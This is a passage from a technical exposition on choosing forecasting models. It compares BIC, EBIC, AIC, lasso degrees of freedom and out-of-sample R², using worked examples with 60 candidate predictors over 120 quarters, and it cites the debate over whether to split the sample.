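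This is the same as assuming that each predictor has a 50% chance of being real, independently of the others. With 60 candidates, the expected number of real predictors is 30, and the prior probability that there are ten or fewer is below one in ten million. Few forecasters looking for a sparse model would knowingly accept that assumption.

EBIC replaces it with a prior that gives less weight to each individual model when there are many others of the same size. For a model with j predictors,

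$$\text{EBIC}_\gamma=\text{BIC}+2\gamma\log\binom{p}{j},\qquad 0\le\gamma\le1.$$

Setting γ to 0 gives ordinary BIC. Setting γ to 1 gives every model size the same prior probability, divided equally among the models of that size (*Bayesian model choice and information criteria in sparse generalized linear models*, 2011).

In the earlier example, this reverses the conclusion. The extra penalty for choosing three predictors out of 60 is 2 log 34,220, or 20.9, which raises the model's score from −2.7 to 18.2. The intercept-only model still scores 4.8, so it is now clearly better. The data are still 43 times as probable under the three-predictor model as under the intercept-only model, but the three-predictor model is one of 34,220 of its size, so its prior odds against the intercept-only model are 1 to 34,220. The posterior odds are therefore about 800 to 1 in favour of the intercept-only model.

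The three predictors reduced T log(RSS/T) by 21.9, but selecting from noise can produce nearly as good a fit. If all 60 candidates were useless, the best three would reduce T log(RSS/T) by about 17 on average, which is more than the BIC penalty of 14.4 for three predictors.

At full strength (γ = 1), the bar for the first predictor rises to about 3.6, and the average number of useless candidates that pass falls to about 0.02. The bar is about 3.4 for the second predictor and 3.3 for the third, because the number of possible models grows more slowly with each step. These values are close to the multiple-testing threshold of 3.34. Kapetanios and colleagues recalculate that threshold at each step from the number of candidates left, so it hardly changes for the first few predictors.

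The forecaster still has to choose γ. Luo and Chen (2011), in *Extended BIC for linear regression models with diverging number of relevant features*, give the condition for consistency when the number of real predictors is fixed and the number of candidates grows as a power of T:

$$\gamma>1-\frac{\log T}{2\log p}.$$

For 120 quarters and 60 candidates, the right-hand side is 0.42. Ordinary BIC meets the condition only if the right-hand side is negative, which requires p to be below √T, or about 11 for 120 quarters. This is a rough guide, because the condition describes what happens as samples grow, and we can infer little from it about the error rate in any one sample. Reducing the error variance does not remove the problem either. *Robust Information Criterion for Model Selection in Sparse High-Dimensional Linear Regression Models* (2022) notes that EBIC is inconsistent if the sample size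 is fixed and the error variance shrinks to zero. A useless predictor's t-statistic has the same distribution however small the errors are.

### What the stricter bar costs

A higher bar also excludes real predictors. The table shows approximate chances for the running example, with each predictor tested on its own against the bar for a first predictor.

| Criterion | Bar for \|t\| | Useless predictors passing, out of 60 | Chance that a real predictor passes if it explains 2% of the variance | 5% | 10% |
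|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 1.41 | 9.4 | 56% | 86% | 99% |
| BIC | 2.19 | 1.7 | 27% | 63% | 93% |
| EBIC, γ = 0.5 | 2.98 | 0.17 | 8% | 32% | 75% |
| EBIC, γ = 1 | 3.60 | 0.02 | 2% | 14% | 52% |

With 120 quarters of data, a predictor that explains 5% of the variance is well worth including, because estimating its coefficient adds forecast error equal to less than 1% of the variance. Full-strength EBIC would still leave it out about six times out of seven.

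Luo and Chen found the same trade-off in simulations. Their smallest design had 100 observations and 150 correlated candidates, four of which were real predictors. They screened the candidates down to 50, produced a sequence of models using SCAD, a relative of the lasso that shrinks large coefficients less, and used each criterion to select one. The table gives averages over 200 simulated datasets. "Found" is the share of the real predictors selected, and "false" is the share of the selected predictors that were useless.

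| Variance explained by the real predictors | BIC | EBIC, γ = 0.77 | EBIC, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 73% found, 57% false | 45% found, 7% false | 38% found, 5% false |
| 60% | 86% found, 48% false | 70% found, 8% false | 63% found, 4% false |
| 80% | 97% found, 36% false | 92% found, 9% false | 91% found, 6% false |

EBIC removed most of the false selections and lost few real predictors when the signal was strong, but it missed more than half of the real predictors when the signal was weaker. This loss nearly disappeared in large samples. With 1,000 observations, 74,622 candidates and the noisiest data, EBIC with γ set by the same rule found 99.9% of the nine real predictors, and 2% of its selections were false. BIC found all nine, but 66% of its selections were false.

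A heavier penalty than those in BIC and EBIC can be worse than either. In *Robust variable screening for regression using factor profiling*, Wang and Van Aelst (2018) compared three penalties on simulated data with 200 observations and 10,000 candidates. On clean data with the weakest signal, BIC selected an average of 3.6 real and 4.5 useless predictors. A version of EBIC that adds a penalty of log T + log p per predictor selected 2.7 real and 1.0 useless. A criterion with a penalty of log T times log p per predictor, which requires a |t| of about 7 for selection, selected 0.97 real and 0.11 useless. For noisy data, Wang and Van Aelst suggest a version of BIC to avoid missing too many real predictors.

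### How to count the lasso's parameters

For a method that searches or shrinks, a forecaster can replace k with the effective degrees of freedom described earlier. Their formal definition is

$$\text{df}=\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{T}\text{Cov}(\hat y_i,y_i),$$

where ŷ here is the fitted value. Zou, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *On the "degrees of freedom" of the lasso*, proved that at a given penalty λ, the number of nonzero lasso coefficients is an unbiased estimate of this quantity. *The degrees of freedom of the Lasso for general design matrix* (2011) extends the result to cases with more predictors than observations.

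A forecaster can therefore score a lasso fit by using its number of nonzero coefficients as the degrees of freedom. This follows directly for AIC, because degrees of freedom measure how much the fit understates prediction error. For BIC, Zou and colleagues use the same count by analogy, replacing the factor 2 with log T. On diabetes data with 64 predictors, BIC selected a lasso model with 11 nonzero coefficients, and a criterion equivalent to AIC selected one with 15. With the ten original predictors, both selected the same seven.

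The count is valid only if the RSS comes from the shrunken coefficients. Many forecasters use the lasso to choose predictors and then re-estimate the coefficients by least squares, which removes the shrinkage that had offset the degrees of freedom added by the search. *Degrees of Freedom and Model Search* (Tibshirani, 2014) shows that with uncorrelated predictors, a refitted lasso has the same degrees of freedom as best subset selection with the same average number of predictors.

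Searching for the best subset can use more degrees of freedom than estimating its coefficients. In one of Tibshirani's simulations, with 20 observations and 10 correlated candidates, best subset selection chose slightly fewer than three predictors on average but used about nine degrees of freedom. The number added by the search also depends on the signal. With 100 uncorrelated candidates, ten of them very strong, the search added almost no degrees of freedom when choosing ten predictors, because it selected the same ten every time. It added more than 30 when choosing about five, because many sets of five fitted almost equally well.

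Refitting the lasso's selected predictors by least squares can also change which method has the lower BIC. Suppose the lasso shrinks every t-statistic toward zero by 2, and one predictor has a t-statistic of 3. Least squares lowers the RSS by 9σ². The lasso keeps only a third of the coefficient and lowers the RSS by 5σ². After BIC's penalty of 4.8 for the added predictor, including it lowers BIC by about 4.2 with least squares but only about 0.2 with the lasso. For any set of predictors, least squares has a lower BIC than the lasso, even when the shrunken coefficients would forecast better.

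To compare the predictors chosen by different methods, a forecaster should therefore refit all the models by least squares and use a penalty that accounts for the number of candidates searched. Luo and Chen do this by calculating EBIC from unshrunken coefficients, with p set to the full number of candidates, not just those left after screening. In the running example, if the forecaster tries four lags of each of the 60 series, p is 240 and the threshold under the full-strength penalty rises from 3.6 to about 4.0.

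Even with the right count, BIC favours methods designed to minimise it. Best subset selection that searches all models for the lowest BIC will have a BIC at least as low as that of any other method refitted by least squares. This follows from the search and is not evidence that best subset selection forecasts better.

### Keeping the fits comparable

BIC scores are comparable only if the models explain the same target over the same observations. A model with more lags often loses a few quarters at the start of the sample. Suppose one of those quarters was a crisis and accounts for 20 of the intercept-only model's RSS of 120. Leaving that quarter out lowers BIC by about 21, nearly as much as the improvement in fit from the three selected predictors. Fitting every model to the quarters available for all of them avoids this problem.

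The target must also be in the same units. Recording 2% inflation as 2 instead of 0.02 adds 1,105 to the BIC of every model fitted to 120 quarters. Some software keeps the constant that the usual formula drops, or divides the score by T, so scores from different programs may not be comparable.

The search also needs a limit on model size. At the split point, a model with 59 predictors generally has an RSS of zero, so its BIC and EBIC are both minus infinity, and a search without a limit would select it. Luo and Chen's consistency result covers only models up to a fixed multiple of the true model's size.

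BIC overstates how much information the forecast errors contain when each forecast covers several periods. If the target is average inflation over the next four quarters, consecutive targets share three of the four quarters, so their errors are correlated even if quarterly inflation is unpredictable. BIC treats the 120 errors as independent.

The effect is large for predictors that change slowly. Suppose a useless predictor has a correlation of 0.9 with its own value one quarter earlier, falling to 0.81 after two quarters and 0.73 after three. The variance of its ordinary t-statistic is then about 3.5 instead of 1. Its chance of passing the BIC threshold rises from 2.9% to 24%, so about 15 of 60 such candidates would pass on average. Even with full-strength EBIC, about three would pass. Using only every fourth quarter would remove the overlap but leave just 30 observations.

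### How often the criteria find the true model

Xu, Ferreira and Tegge (2025) compared BIC, AIC and the cross-validated lasso in *What is in the model?*, using simulations with 50 to 6,400 independent observations. They varied the noise and the correlation between predictors, and generated 100 datasets for each combination. In one design, three of the six candidate predictors belonged to the true model, and they searched all 64 possible models. In another, 25 of the 50 candidates did, and they searched with a genetic algorithm, which explores models by randomly changing and recombining them.

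With six candidates, BIC's chance of choosing exactly the true model approached 100% as the sample grew. AIC levelled off at about 69%, and the cross-validated lasso never exceeded 23%. With uncorrelated predictors, BIC needed 100 to 200 observations to come close to its best rate when the effects were large and 1,600 to 3,200 when they were small.

With 50 candidates, BIC needed about 3,200 observations to find the exact model, even when effects were large. AIC and the cross-validated lasso almost never found it. AIC's fixed threshold for adding a predictor implies this result, because if each of 25 useless predictors has a 16% chance of entering, all of them stay out in only about 1.4% of samples. Even in large samples, about 13% of the predictors AIC chose were useless, as were 30% of those the cross-validated lasso chose. For BIC, the share approached zero.

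The large design suits BIC unusually well. BIC gives every model equal prior weight, which implies that on average half the candidates have real effects, and in this design exactly half do. The signals are also strong for economic data. When the predictors are uncorrelated, the 25 with real effects together explain 80% of the variance if those effects are large and 20% if they are small.

Xu and colleagues measured whether each method found the right predictors, not how well it forecast. The cross-validated lasso did worst at finding the exact model, but in small samples it included more of the real predictors than the other methods did. It also shrinks the coefficients of the irrelevant predictors it selects, so each one adds less error to a forecast than it would after a least-squares refit.

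## Why can the two scores rank the same models differently?

BIC depends on how well a model fits the whole sample, whereas out-of-sample R² depends only on the fit added after the split point. Out-of-sample R² also penalizes each extra predictor much less. A model with several weak predictors can therefore have the better out-of-sample R² but the worse BIC. An exact formula connects the two scores for least-squares models that keep the same predictors throughout an expanding window.

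### From forecast errors to residuals

Let e_t be the error in forecasting quarter t with coefficients estimated on the t − 1 quarters before it. The forecaster then adds quarter t to the sample and estimates the coefficients again. The new fit moves towards the new observation, so the residual for quarter t is smaller than the forecast error, while the fit to the earlier quarters gets slightly worse. The net effect is

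$$\text{RSS}_t=\text{RSS}_{t-1}+(1-h_t)\,e_t^2,$$

where h_t is the leverage of the newest observation among the first t. For the historical mean, h_t is 1/t. Suppose the first two values are 1 and 3, so their mean is 2 and the RSS is 2. If the third value is 5, the forecast error is 3 and its square is 9. The new mean is 3 and the new RSS is 8, a rise of 6, which is two-thirds of 9.

Adding up these changes over the evaluation period gives

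$$\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}e_t^2=\text{RSS}_T-\text{RSS}_m+\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}h_t e_t^2.$$

With k estimated coefficients, including the intercept, the leverages of t observations add up to k, so the newest observation has a leverage of about k/t on average. If the errors have variance σ², the last sum is about kσ² log(T/m), which is the estimation cost derived earlier. Therefore

$$\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}e_t^2\approx\text{RSS}_T-\text{RSS}_m+k\sigma^2\log(T/m).$$

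In the running example, log(120/60) is 0.69, so each coefficient adds 0.69σ² to the sum of squared forecast errors.

The connection with BIC is easiest to see if the forecaster knows σ². BIC is then RSS_T/σ² + k log T, up to a constant that is the same for every model. Subtracting the BIC that the same model had at the split point gives

$$\text{BIC}_T-\text{BIC}_m=\frac{\text{RSS}_T-\text{RSS}_m}{\sigma^2}+k\log(T/m)\approx\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_{t=m+1}^{T}e_t^2.$$

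Out-of-sample R² ranks models by how little their BIC rises during the evaluation period. BIC includes the extra forecast error from having to estimate the coefficients throughout the sample, while out-of-sample R² includes it only from quarter 61 onwards, when the forecaster already has 60 quarters of data.

### A worked example

Suppose σ² is 1 and the forecaster compares two models, A with one predictor and B with six. The forecast errors in the table come from the approximation above.

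| Model | RSS, first 60 quarters | RSS, all 120 quarters | BIC relative to the mean | Sum of squared forecast errors | Out-of-sample R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 60 | 120 | 0 | 60.7 | 0% |
| A | 54 | 108 | −7.9 | 55.4 | 8.7% |
| B | 50 | 98 | +4.4 | 52.9 | 12.9% |

Model A has the lower BIC, but model B has the higher out-of-sample R². B's five extra predictors lower T log(RSS/T) by 11.7, which is less than the 23.9 they add to the BIC penalty. Over the last 60 quarters, however, the RSS grows by 54 for A and 48 for B. This difference of 6 is larger than the 3.5 that estimating the extra coefficients adds to B's total squared forecast error.

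The fit in the first half also affects out-of-sample R². If B fit the full 120 quarters equally well but its RSS for the first 60 were 44 instead of 50, its full-sample BIC would not change. But its squared forecast errors would add up to 58.9, and its out-of-sample R² would fall to 3.0%, well below A's, because more of its advantage over the mean would have come before the split point.

Neither ranking is enough to tell which model would better forecast quarter 121. If the forecaster chose B's predictors in advance, five useless extra predictors would lower the RSS by about 5 on average. That leaves about 5 of the observed reduction of 10 as real improvement, or 0.042 per quarter. Estimating five more coefficients on 120 quarters adds the same amount, 5/120, to the expected squared forecast error, so the two models should forecast about equally well. The AIC values are also close, at −10.6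 for A and −12.3 for B relative to the mean.

BIC favours A by a much larger margin because it also includes the early quarters, when a forecaster using B would have had little data for estimating seven coefficients.

### How often does a useless predictor get in?

Now suppose the forecaster is deciding whether to add one predictor to a model. The predictor lowers the RSS by about σ² times its squared t-statistic. By the formula above, adding it improves out-of-sample R² when

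$$t_T^2-t_m^2>\log(T/m),$$

where t_T is its t-statistic in the full sample and t_m is its t-statistic in the first m quarters. Hansen and Timmermann, in *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* (2015), prove a general version for large samples. A Wald statistic measures the evidence that a set of coefficients is not zero, and for a single coefficient it is the squared t-statistic. The out-of-sample comparison of two nested models is equivalent to the Wald statistic from the full sample minus the one from the first part, with a deduction for estimation.

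The approximation works well in moderate samples. In Hansen and Timmermann's simulations with 200 observations, the actual out-of-sample statistic and the version based on Wald statistics had correlations between 0.93 and 0.98. Some of those comparisons used only 34 forecasts.

With a half-way split, adding a predictor improves out-of-sample R² if its full-sample t² exceeds its first-half t² by more than 0.69. A predictor with a t-statistic of 1 in the full sample and 0.4 in the first half passes, because 1 − 0.16 is 0.84. A predictor with a t-statistic of 3 in both fails, because the difference is 0. AIC and BIC use only the full-sample t², which must be above about 2 for AIC and 4.79 for BIC, so both reject the first predictor and accept the second.

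If the predictor is useless, Hansen and Timmermann show that the difference between the two squared t-statistics has a simple distribution in large samples. It is the distribution of

$$\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\left(Z_1^2-Z_2^2\right),\qquad \rho=m/T,$$

where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. At a half-way split, the predictor passes if Z₁² − Z₂² is above 0.98. This difference equals (Z₁ − Z₂)(Z₁ + Z₂), which is distributed as twice the product of two independent standard normals. The predictor therefore passes when that product is above 0.49, which has a probability of 20.8%.

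The same calculation gives the chances for other split points. The table also shows the average penalty per coefficient, on the same scale as AIC and BIC, from a formula that Ing (2007), in *Accumulated Prediction Errors, Information Criteria and Optimal Forecasting for Autoregressive Time Series*, derives for forecasts that start partway through a sample:

$$1+\frac{\log(1/\rho)}{1-\rho}.$$

| Rule, with 120 quarters | Average penalty per coefficient | Chance that a useless predictor passes |
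|---|---|---|
| Out-of-sample, starting after 12 quarters | 3.56 | 8% |
| Out-of-sample, starting after 30 | 2.85 | 14% |
| Out-of-sample, starting after 60 | 2.39 | 21% |
| Out-of-sample, starting after 90 | 2.15 | 28% |
| AIC | 2 | 16% |
| BIC | 4.79 | 3% |

For the half-way split, estimation adds 0.69 to the error over half the sample, equivalent to 1.39 over the whole. Ing's formula adds 1 because a useless predictor lowers the full-sample RSS by σ² on average, which the penalties in AIC and BIC have to offset. The reduction does not affect the out-of-sample comparison on average, because the first-half RSS falls by the same amount.

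The half-way split has a slightly heavier average penalty than AIC, but it lets in more useless predictors. A full-sample criterion with a penalty of 2.39 would let in about 12%. The other 9 percentage points of the half-way split's rate come from random variation in the first-half statistic. If all 60 candidates were useless and the forecaster tried adding each one alone, about 12 would improve out-of-sample R², compared with about nine that would pass with AIC.

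Out-of-sample comparison also misses more real predictors than AIC does. The following chances use the same large-sample approximation and a half-way split.

| Rule | Useless predictor passes | Predictor explaining 5% of the variance passes | Predictor explaining 10% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-sample R² | 21% | 74% | 89% |
| AIC | 16% | 86% | 99% |
| BIC | 3% | 63% | 93% |

AIC does better than out-of-sample R² in all three columns. BIC does better on the useless predictor and the stronger one, but it misses the weaker one more often. These comparisons assume constant coefficients and a forecaster who tests a single predictor chosen in advance.

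A late split makes real predictors harder to detect. Hansen and Timmermann calculate that starting the evaluation three-quarters of the way through the sample, instead of one-quarter, reduces statistical power as much as discarding 42% of the data. In the running example, the evaluation would start after 90 quarters instead of 30.

Out-of-sample R² has an advantage when each forecast covers several quarters. As shown earlier, when the target is average inflation over the next four quarters, a useless, slow-moving predictor's chance of passing the threshold rises from 3% to about 24% for BIC and from 16% to about 45% for AIC. The overlap between targets inflates the full-sample statistic, the first-half statistic and the loss from estimation error in the same proportion. Hansen and Timmermann's distribution therefore implies that the predictor's chance of passing the out-of-sample comparison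 stays at about 21%, although the approximation is likely to be rougher for a slow-moving predictor in a short sample.

A forecaster can also correct the full-sample test directly. Hansen and Timmermann point out that a robust variance estimate makes it easy to adapt the usual Wald test to errors whose variance changes. With such errors, the critical values of the out-of-sample test depend on additional unknown quantities.

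### What happens as the sample grows

In large samples, out-of-sample comparison can behave like either BIC or AIC, depending on how much of the sample comes before the first forecast.

Wei (1992), in *On Predictive Least Squares Principles*, studies Jorma Rissanen's criterion, which selects the model with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors. The forecasts start as soon as there are enough data to estimate the models. If the starting date stays fixed while the sample grows, the RSS before that date also stays fixed, and the penalty of log T − log m grows at the same rate as BIC's. Wei gives conditions under which the criterion is selection-consistent and studies when it becomes equivalent to BIC.

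There is also a direct reason to expect this equivalence. By the rules of probability, the marginal likelihood that BIC approximates is a product of one-step forecasts:

$$p(y\mid M)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},M).$$

BIC is based on an approximation to the model's marginal likelihood, which is the product of the probability densities that the model assigned to each outcome, given the earlier ones. BIC therefore approximately scores a series of out-of-sample forecasts that starts with the first observation, when the forecaster has only a prior distribution for the coefficients.

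The equivalence is of limited use in a short sample. With 120 quarters, the out-of-sample comparison would have to start after about three quarters to have the same average penalty as BIC, and three observations are too few to estimate model B's seven coefficients. If the comparison starts after 12 quarters, a useless predictor has an 8% chance of passing, which falls to about 2% only when the sample reaches 1,200 quarters. Wei proposed another criterion, based on the Fisher information, to avoid some of the problems with accumulated prediction errors in finite samples.

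Forecasters more often hold back a fixed share of the data, such as half, and the chance of admitting a useless predictor then stays at 21% however large the sample becomes. Kilian and Inoue proved the general result in *On the Selection of Forecasting Models* (2006) for stationary data, whose means, variances and correlations over time do not change. Under suitable conditions, information criteria eventually select the best approximating model among the candidates, while selection by simulated out-of-sample errors still has a positive probability of choosing a model that is too large.

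Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, reconcile this result with Wei's. Out-of-sample selection is consistent if the evaluation period eventually covers nearly the whole sample, and behaves like AIC if the period covers a fixed share. They also warn against requiring the larger model to pass a significance test on its forecast errors before choosing it over the simpler one. This test reduces the number of useless predictors, but may also exclude some that would have improved the forecasts.

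Choosing models that are too large matters less if the goal is accurate forecasts and the true model has many small effects. Ing studied this case for autoregressions, which forecast a series from its own past values, when the true model has infinitely many lags. The best starting point depends on how quickly the influence of distant lags declines:

- If it declines exponentially, starting after any fixed share of the sample is asymptotically efficient. BIC is not efficient in this case.
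- If it declines more slowly, as a power of the lag, a fixed share is not efficient. The start has to move gradually towards the end of the sample, which brings the average penalty down to AIC's 2.

If the true model has only a finite number of lags, selection is consistent only when the first forecast instead comes after a shrinking share of the sample. A forecaster does not know which case applies, so choosing the starting point raises the same problem as choosing between AIC and BIC.

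Ing's results also cover a simpler choice than the one in the running example. The candidate models have one lag, two lags and so on, up to a maximum that grows more slowly than the square root of the sample size (about 11 for a sample of 120). The running example allows any combination of 60 candidate predictors, which gives far more models, and the theorem doesn't establish which start would work best there.

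### The noise that splitting adds

Hirano and Wright (2013), in *Forecasting with Model Uncertainty*, explain why out-of-sample selection is less accurate than its average penalty suggests. They consider predictors so weak that even with a large sample, it is uncertain which ones to include. They model this by letting the coefficients shrink in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the sample size, so that the t-statistics neither grow nor vanish as T increases.

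With constant coefficients, the full-sample estimates contain all the relevant information in large samples. How the evidence built up over time adds only noise that is independent of those estimates. Unlike AIC, out-of-sample selection depends on this path, so it can choose different models for two samples with the same full-sample estimates.

A half-way split makes this concrete. Let t₁ and t₂ be a predictor's t-statistics in the first and second halves. If the error variance is constant, the full-sample t-statistic is about (t₁ + t₂)/√2. The difference between the halves, D = (t₂ − t₁)/√2, is independent of it and has a standard normal distribution if the coefficient is constant. Adding the predictor improves out-of-sample R² if

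$$\frac{t_T^2}{2}+t_T D-\frac{D^2}{2}>0.69.$$

For a given full-sample t-statistic, the result therefore depends on a random draw of D.

| Full-sample t-statistic | Chance of improving out-of-sample R² | Lowers AIC? | Lowers BIC? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | No | No |
| 2 | 72% | Yes | No |
| 3 | 86% | Yes | Yes |

If the coefficient may have changed, D is no longer pure noise. A larger t-statistic in the second half could then mean that the predictor has become more useful, which the full-sample statistic doesn't show.

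Hirano and Wright compare three ways of choosing a forecasting model. The first applies AIC to the full sample. The second chooses the model by out-of-sample errors, then re-estimates it on all the data. The third chooses the model with AIC on the first half of the data and estimates its coefficients only on the second half. For many sizes of the true coefficients, full-sample AIC gives the most accurate forecasts, followed by out-of-sample selection and then the split-sample method, but no method is best for every size.

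Simulations with 100 observations and one or three candidate predictors give much the same order. Averaging over many simulated or resampled versions of the data, as bagging does, removes much of the noise and can reverse the order.

BIC is also risky in this setting. Its threshold rises with the sample size while the t-statistics of the weak predictors do not, so it eventually excludes all of them. Excluding them is harmless when their coefficients are tiny, but can make forecasts less accurate when the coefficients are just below the threshold.

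### When the method selects again at every date

When a method can select different predictors at each date, its forecast errors come from several models, so their link to the RSS no longer holds in this form.

Suppose all 60 candidates are useless and independent, and the method always selects the one with the largest squared t-statistic, which averages 6.8. The average gain in fit exceeds the BIC penalty of 4.79, so the selected predictor lowers BIC by about 2 on average. If the forecaster repeats the selection at every date, the expected out-of-sample R² is about −8%, because the predictor selected at each date is unrelated to the next outcome. The selected predictor also raises full-strength EBIC on average, because the EBIC penalty for the first predictor is 13.0.

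The out-of-sample result changes if the forecaster selects the predictor once on all 120 quarters and repeats only the estimation, as Kapetanios and colleagues did in their emissions application. The selected predictor still has an average squared t-statistic of 6.8 in the full sample, but only 3.9 in the first half. Subtracting 3.9 and the 0.7 lost to estimation error from 6.8 leaves a gain of 2.2. The expected out-of-sample R² is then about +3.6%, even though the predictor is useless.

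The approximation does not apply directly to the lasso either, because the lasso shrinks its coefficients. Refitting the model by least squares on the selected predictors would make the approximation apply for a fixed set of predictors, but the out-of-sample R² would then measure the accuracy of the refitted model's forecasts instead of the lasso's.

### Is there any reason to split the sample?

In *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, Diebold (2012) argues that researchers who want to compare models should usually use the full sample, because he sees little reason to discard part of the data when they have the models. Diebold co-developed the Diebold–Mariano test, and says he and his coauthor intended it for comparing forecasts. Some forecasts come from surveys, financial markets or expert judgment, so there may be no model to fit and no RSS from which to calculate BIC.

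Diebold argues that out-of-sample comparisons of models waste data. He starts with two nested linear models with normal errors, the larger of which is true. The most powerful test of whether the extra coefficients are zero is the F-test, which uses residual sums of squares from the full sample. A Bayesian comparison also uses all the data, through the marginal likelihood. When there are many models, BIC is consistent for selection and AIC is asymptotically efficient. Selection by accumulated prediction errors can also be consistent, but it takes more computation, and Diebold expects BIC to do better in finite samples because it uses all the data. He later welcomed Hansen and Timmermann's result on Wald statistics as confirmation of his argument.

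Diebold also rejects the idea that a forecaster has to hold back data to guard against overfitting. AIC and BIC do so by increasing the in-sample mean squared error. The models' order by BIC is the same as their order by

$$T^{k/T}\times\frac{\text{RSS}}{T},$$

and for AIC the multiplier is e^(2k/T). In the worked example, model B has an in-sample mean squared error of 0.82. The BIC multiplier of 1.32 raises it to 1.08, and the AIC multiplier of 1.12 raises it to 0.92.

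This argument is strong when the coefficients are stable and the forecaster is comparing only a few models. It is a weaker defence of ordinary BIC with 60 candidate predictors, because BIC's penalty does not account for the number of candidates searched. Diebold acknowledges that F-tests work poorly for choosing among many models. F-tests also do not test whether a predictor with a real effect is strong enough to improve the forecasts.

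Hansen and Timmermann (2015), in *Comment*, reply that out-of-sample tests are harder to pass by trying many models. They simulated 50 observations of a target that none of the candidate predictors could forecast. They then fitted every model with a given number of predictors and checked whether the best one beat the true model by more than the 5% critical value for a single model. With 25 candidates, the chance of finding such a model in-sample was over 70%. On a fresh sample, the chance for four-predictor models reached 5% only with 20 candidates, which give 4,845 possible models.

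The in-sample test in this simulation does not adjust for the search over predictors. Its critical value for four predictors is 9.49, whereas full-strength EBIC would require an improvement of about 33 to choose four out of 20 candidates with 50 observations. The simulation therefore shows that out-of-sample tests are safer than unadjusted in-sample tests, but not that they are safer than a criterion that penalises the number of models. Hansen and Timmermann add that the argument for out-of-sample tests is weaker if researchers compensate larger models for their estimation error, as the Clark–West test does. Trying several split points also lets researchers search for a favourable result.

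Both sides agree that out-of-sample forecasts are useful for studying particular historical periods. Diebold suggests first comparing models on the full sample, then examining the forecast errors quarter by quarter to see when and why one did better. Rapach, Strauss and Zhou used out-of-sample methods in 2010 to argue that stock returns are predictable in recessions but not in expansions. Hansen and Timmermann also value a record of forecast errors over time when relationships are unstable, because it can show when a method worked.

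Out-of-sample forecasts can also show how a method would have performed with the information available at the time. For many economic series, though not for financial prices, this requires the figures as first published, because statistical agencies later revise them. Diebold notes that researchers comparing models rarely use these original figures. If the running example uses today's revised data for quarter 60, its forecast for quarter 61 depends on information that nobody had then.

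Hansen and Timmermann recommend reporting both in-sample and out-of-sample results. They consider a good out-of-sample result more likely to be spurious if the same model fits poorly in-sample. For example, the predictor with a t-statistic of 1 in the full sample and 0.4 in the first half improves out-of-sample R², but the full sample gives little reason to think it has any effect.

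## How far can one split of a short sample mislead?

A score from 60 held-back quarters is too imprecise to reliably distinguish a modestly useful method from a useless one. If a method's true out-of-sample R² is 5%, its measured score has a standard error of almost 6 percentage points, even when the forecaster knows the coefficients. Trying several split points, window lengths or methods and reporting the best result also biases the score upward. Holding data back still gives some protection against overfitting if those quarters aren't used to choose the model.

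### The standard error of the score

Suppose that the forecaster knows the true mean and coefficients, and measure the target in units that give it a variance of 1. Let f be the difference between the method's forecast and the mean, and u the part of the target that the method does not predict. The mean's error is then f + u and the method's is u, so the method reduces the squared error in each quarter by

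$$d=(f+u)^2-u^2=f^2+2fu.$$

The average of d is ρ², the population R². If f and u are independent and normal, the variance of d is 4ρ² − 2ρ⁴. With P forecasts, independent from one quarter to the next, the standard error of out-of-sample R² is therefore about

$$\sqrt{\frac{4\rho^2-2\rho^4}{P}}\approx\frac{2\rho}{\sqrt P}.$$

With a ρ² of 5% and 60 forecasts, the standard error of the out-of-sample R² is 5.7 percentage points. Allowing for chance variation in the denominator of R² lowers it only to 5.5. Most of the noise comes from the term 2fu, which is positive when the surprise has the same sign as the forecast. Its standard deviation is 0.44, almost nine times the average gain of 0.05.

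| True R² | Standard error with 60 forecasts | Chance of a negative score | Quarters needed for the true R² to equal two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.6 points | 29% | 792 |
| 5% | 5.7 points | 19% | 312 |
| 10% | 8.0 points | 10% | 152 |
| 20% | 10.9 points | 3% | 72 |

For a true R² of 5%, the last column comes to 78 years of held-back data.

Estimating the coefficients makes the problem worse. Suppose three predictors, fixed in advance, have a joint population R² of 5%. In the running example, estimation lowers their expected score to 1.7% and raises its standard error to about 6.8 points, so the model beats the historical mean in about 58% of samples. Three useless predictors have an expected score of −3.5% with a standard error of 4.1 points, and they beat the mean in about 16% of samples. A positive score is thus about three and a half times as likely if the predictors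 have an R² of 5% as it is if they are useless. This is some evidence for the predictors, but not enough to remove serious initial doubts about them.

In practice, the forecaster has to estimate the standard error from the forecast errors themselves. Hawinkel and colleagues provide an unbiased estimator of out-of-sample R² together with a standard error, as Tipton notes. For a simple large-sample approximation, the forecaster can calculate

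$$g_t=(1-R^2_{\text{OOS}})(y_t-\bar y_t)^2-(y_t-\hat y_t)^2$$

for each quarter. These values average zero by construction. Their standard deviation, divided by √P and by the benchmark's MSPE, approximates the standard error of the score.

This calculation treats the quarters as independent. If the g's are positively correlated over time, the standard error is too small. Let r_j be the correlation between values of g that are j quarters apart. The variance of the score is then larger by a factor of about

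$$1+2\sum_{j\ge1}r_j.$$

If the correlation between neighbouring quarters is 0.3 and fades geometrically, the factor is 1.86, and 60 quarters contain about as much information as 32 independent ones. The forecaster can estimate these correlations and correct for them, but with only 60 observations the correction is imprecise.

### Overlapping targets and crisis quarters

Forecasting several quarters at once creates this correlation because the targets overlap. If the target is average inflation over the next four quarters, the unpredictable parts of neighbouring targets have a correlation of 0.75. If the forecasts also change slowly, with a correlation of 0.9 from one quarter to the next, the factor is about 3.5. Sixty forecasts then carry about as much information as 17 independent ones. For a true R² of 5%, the standard error rises from 5.7 to almost 11 percentage points.

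A single crisis can also dominate the score. Suppose the method and the historical mean each have squared errors totaling 59 over 59 ordinary quarters. In the remaining quarter, the target falls 5 units below the mean.

| Method's forecast for the crisis quarter | Method's squared error in that quarter | Out-of-sample R² over all 60 quarters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 unit below the mean | 16 | 10.7% |
| Equal to the mean | 25 | 0% |
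| 1 unit above the mean | 36 | −13.1% |

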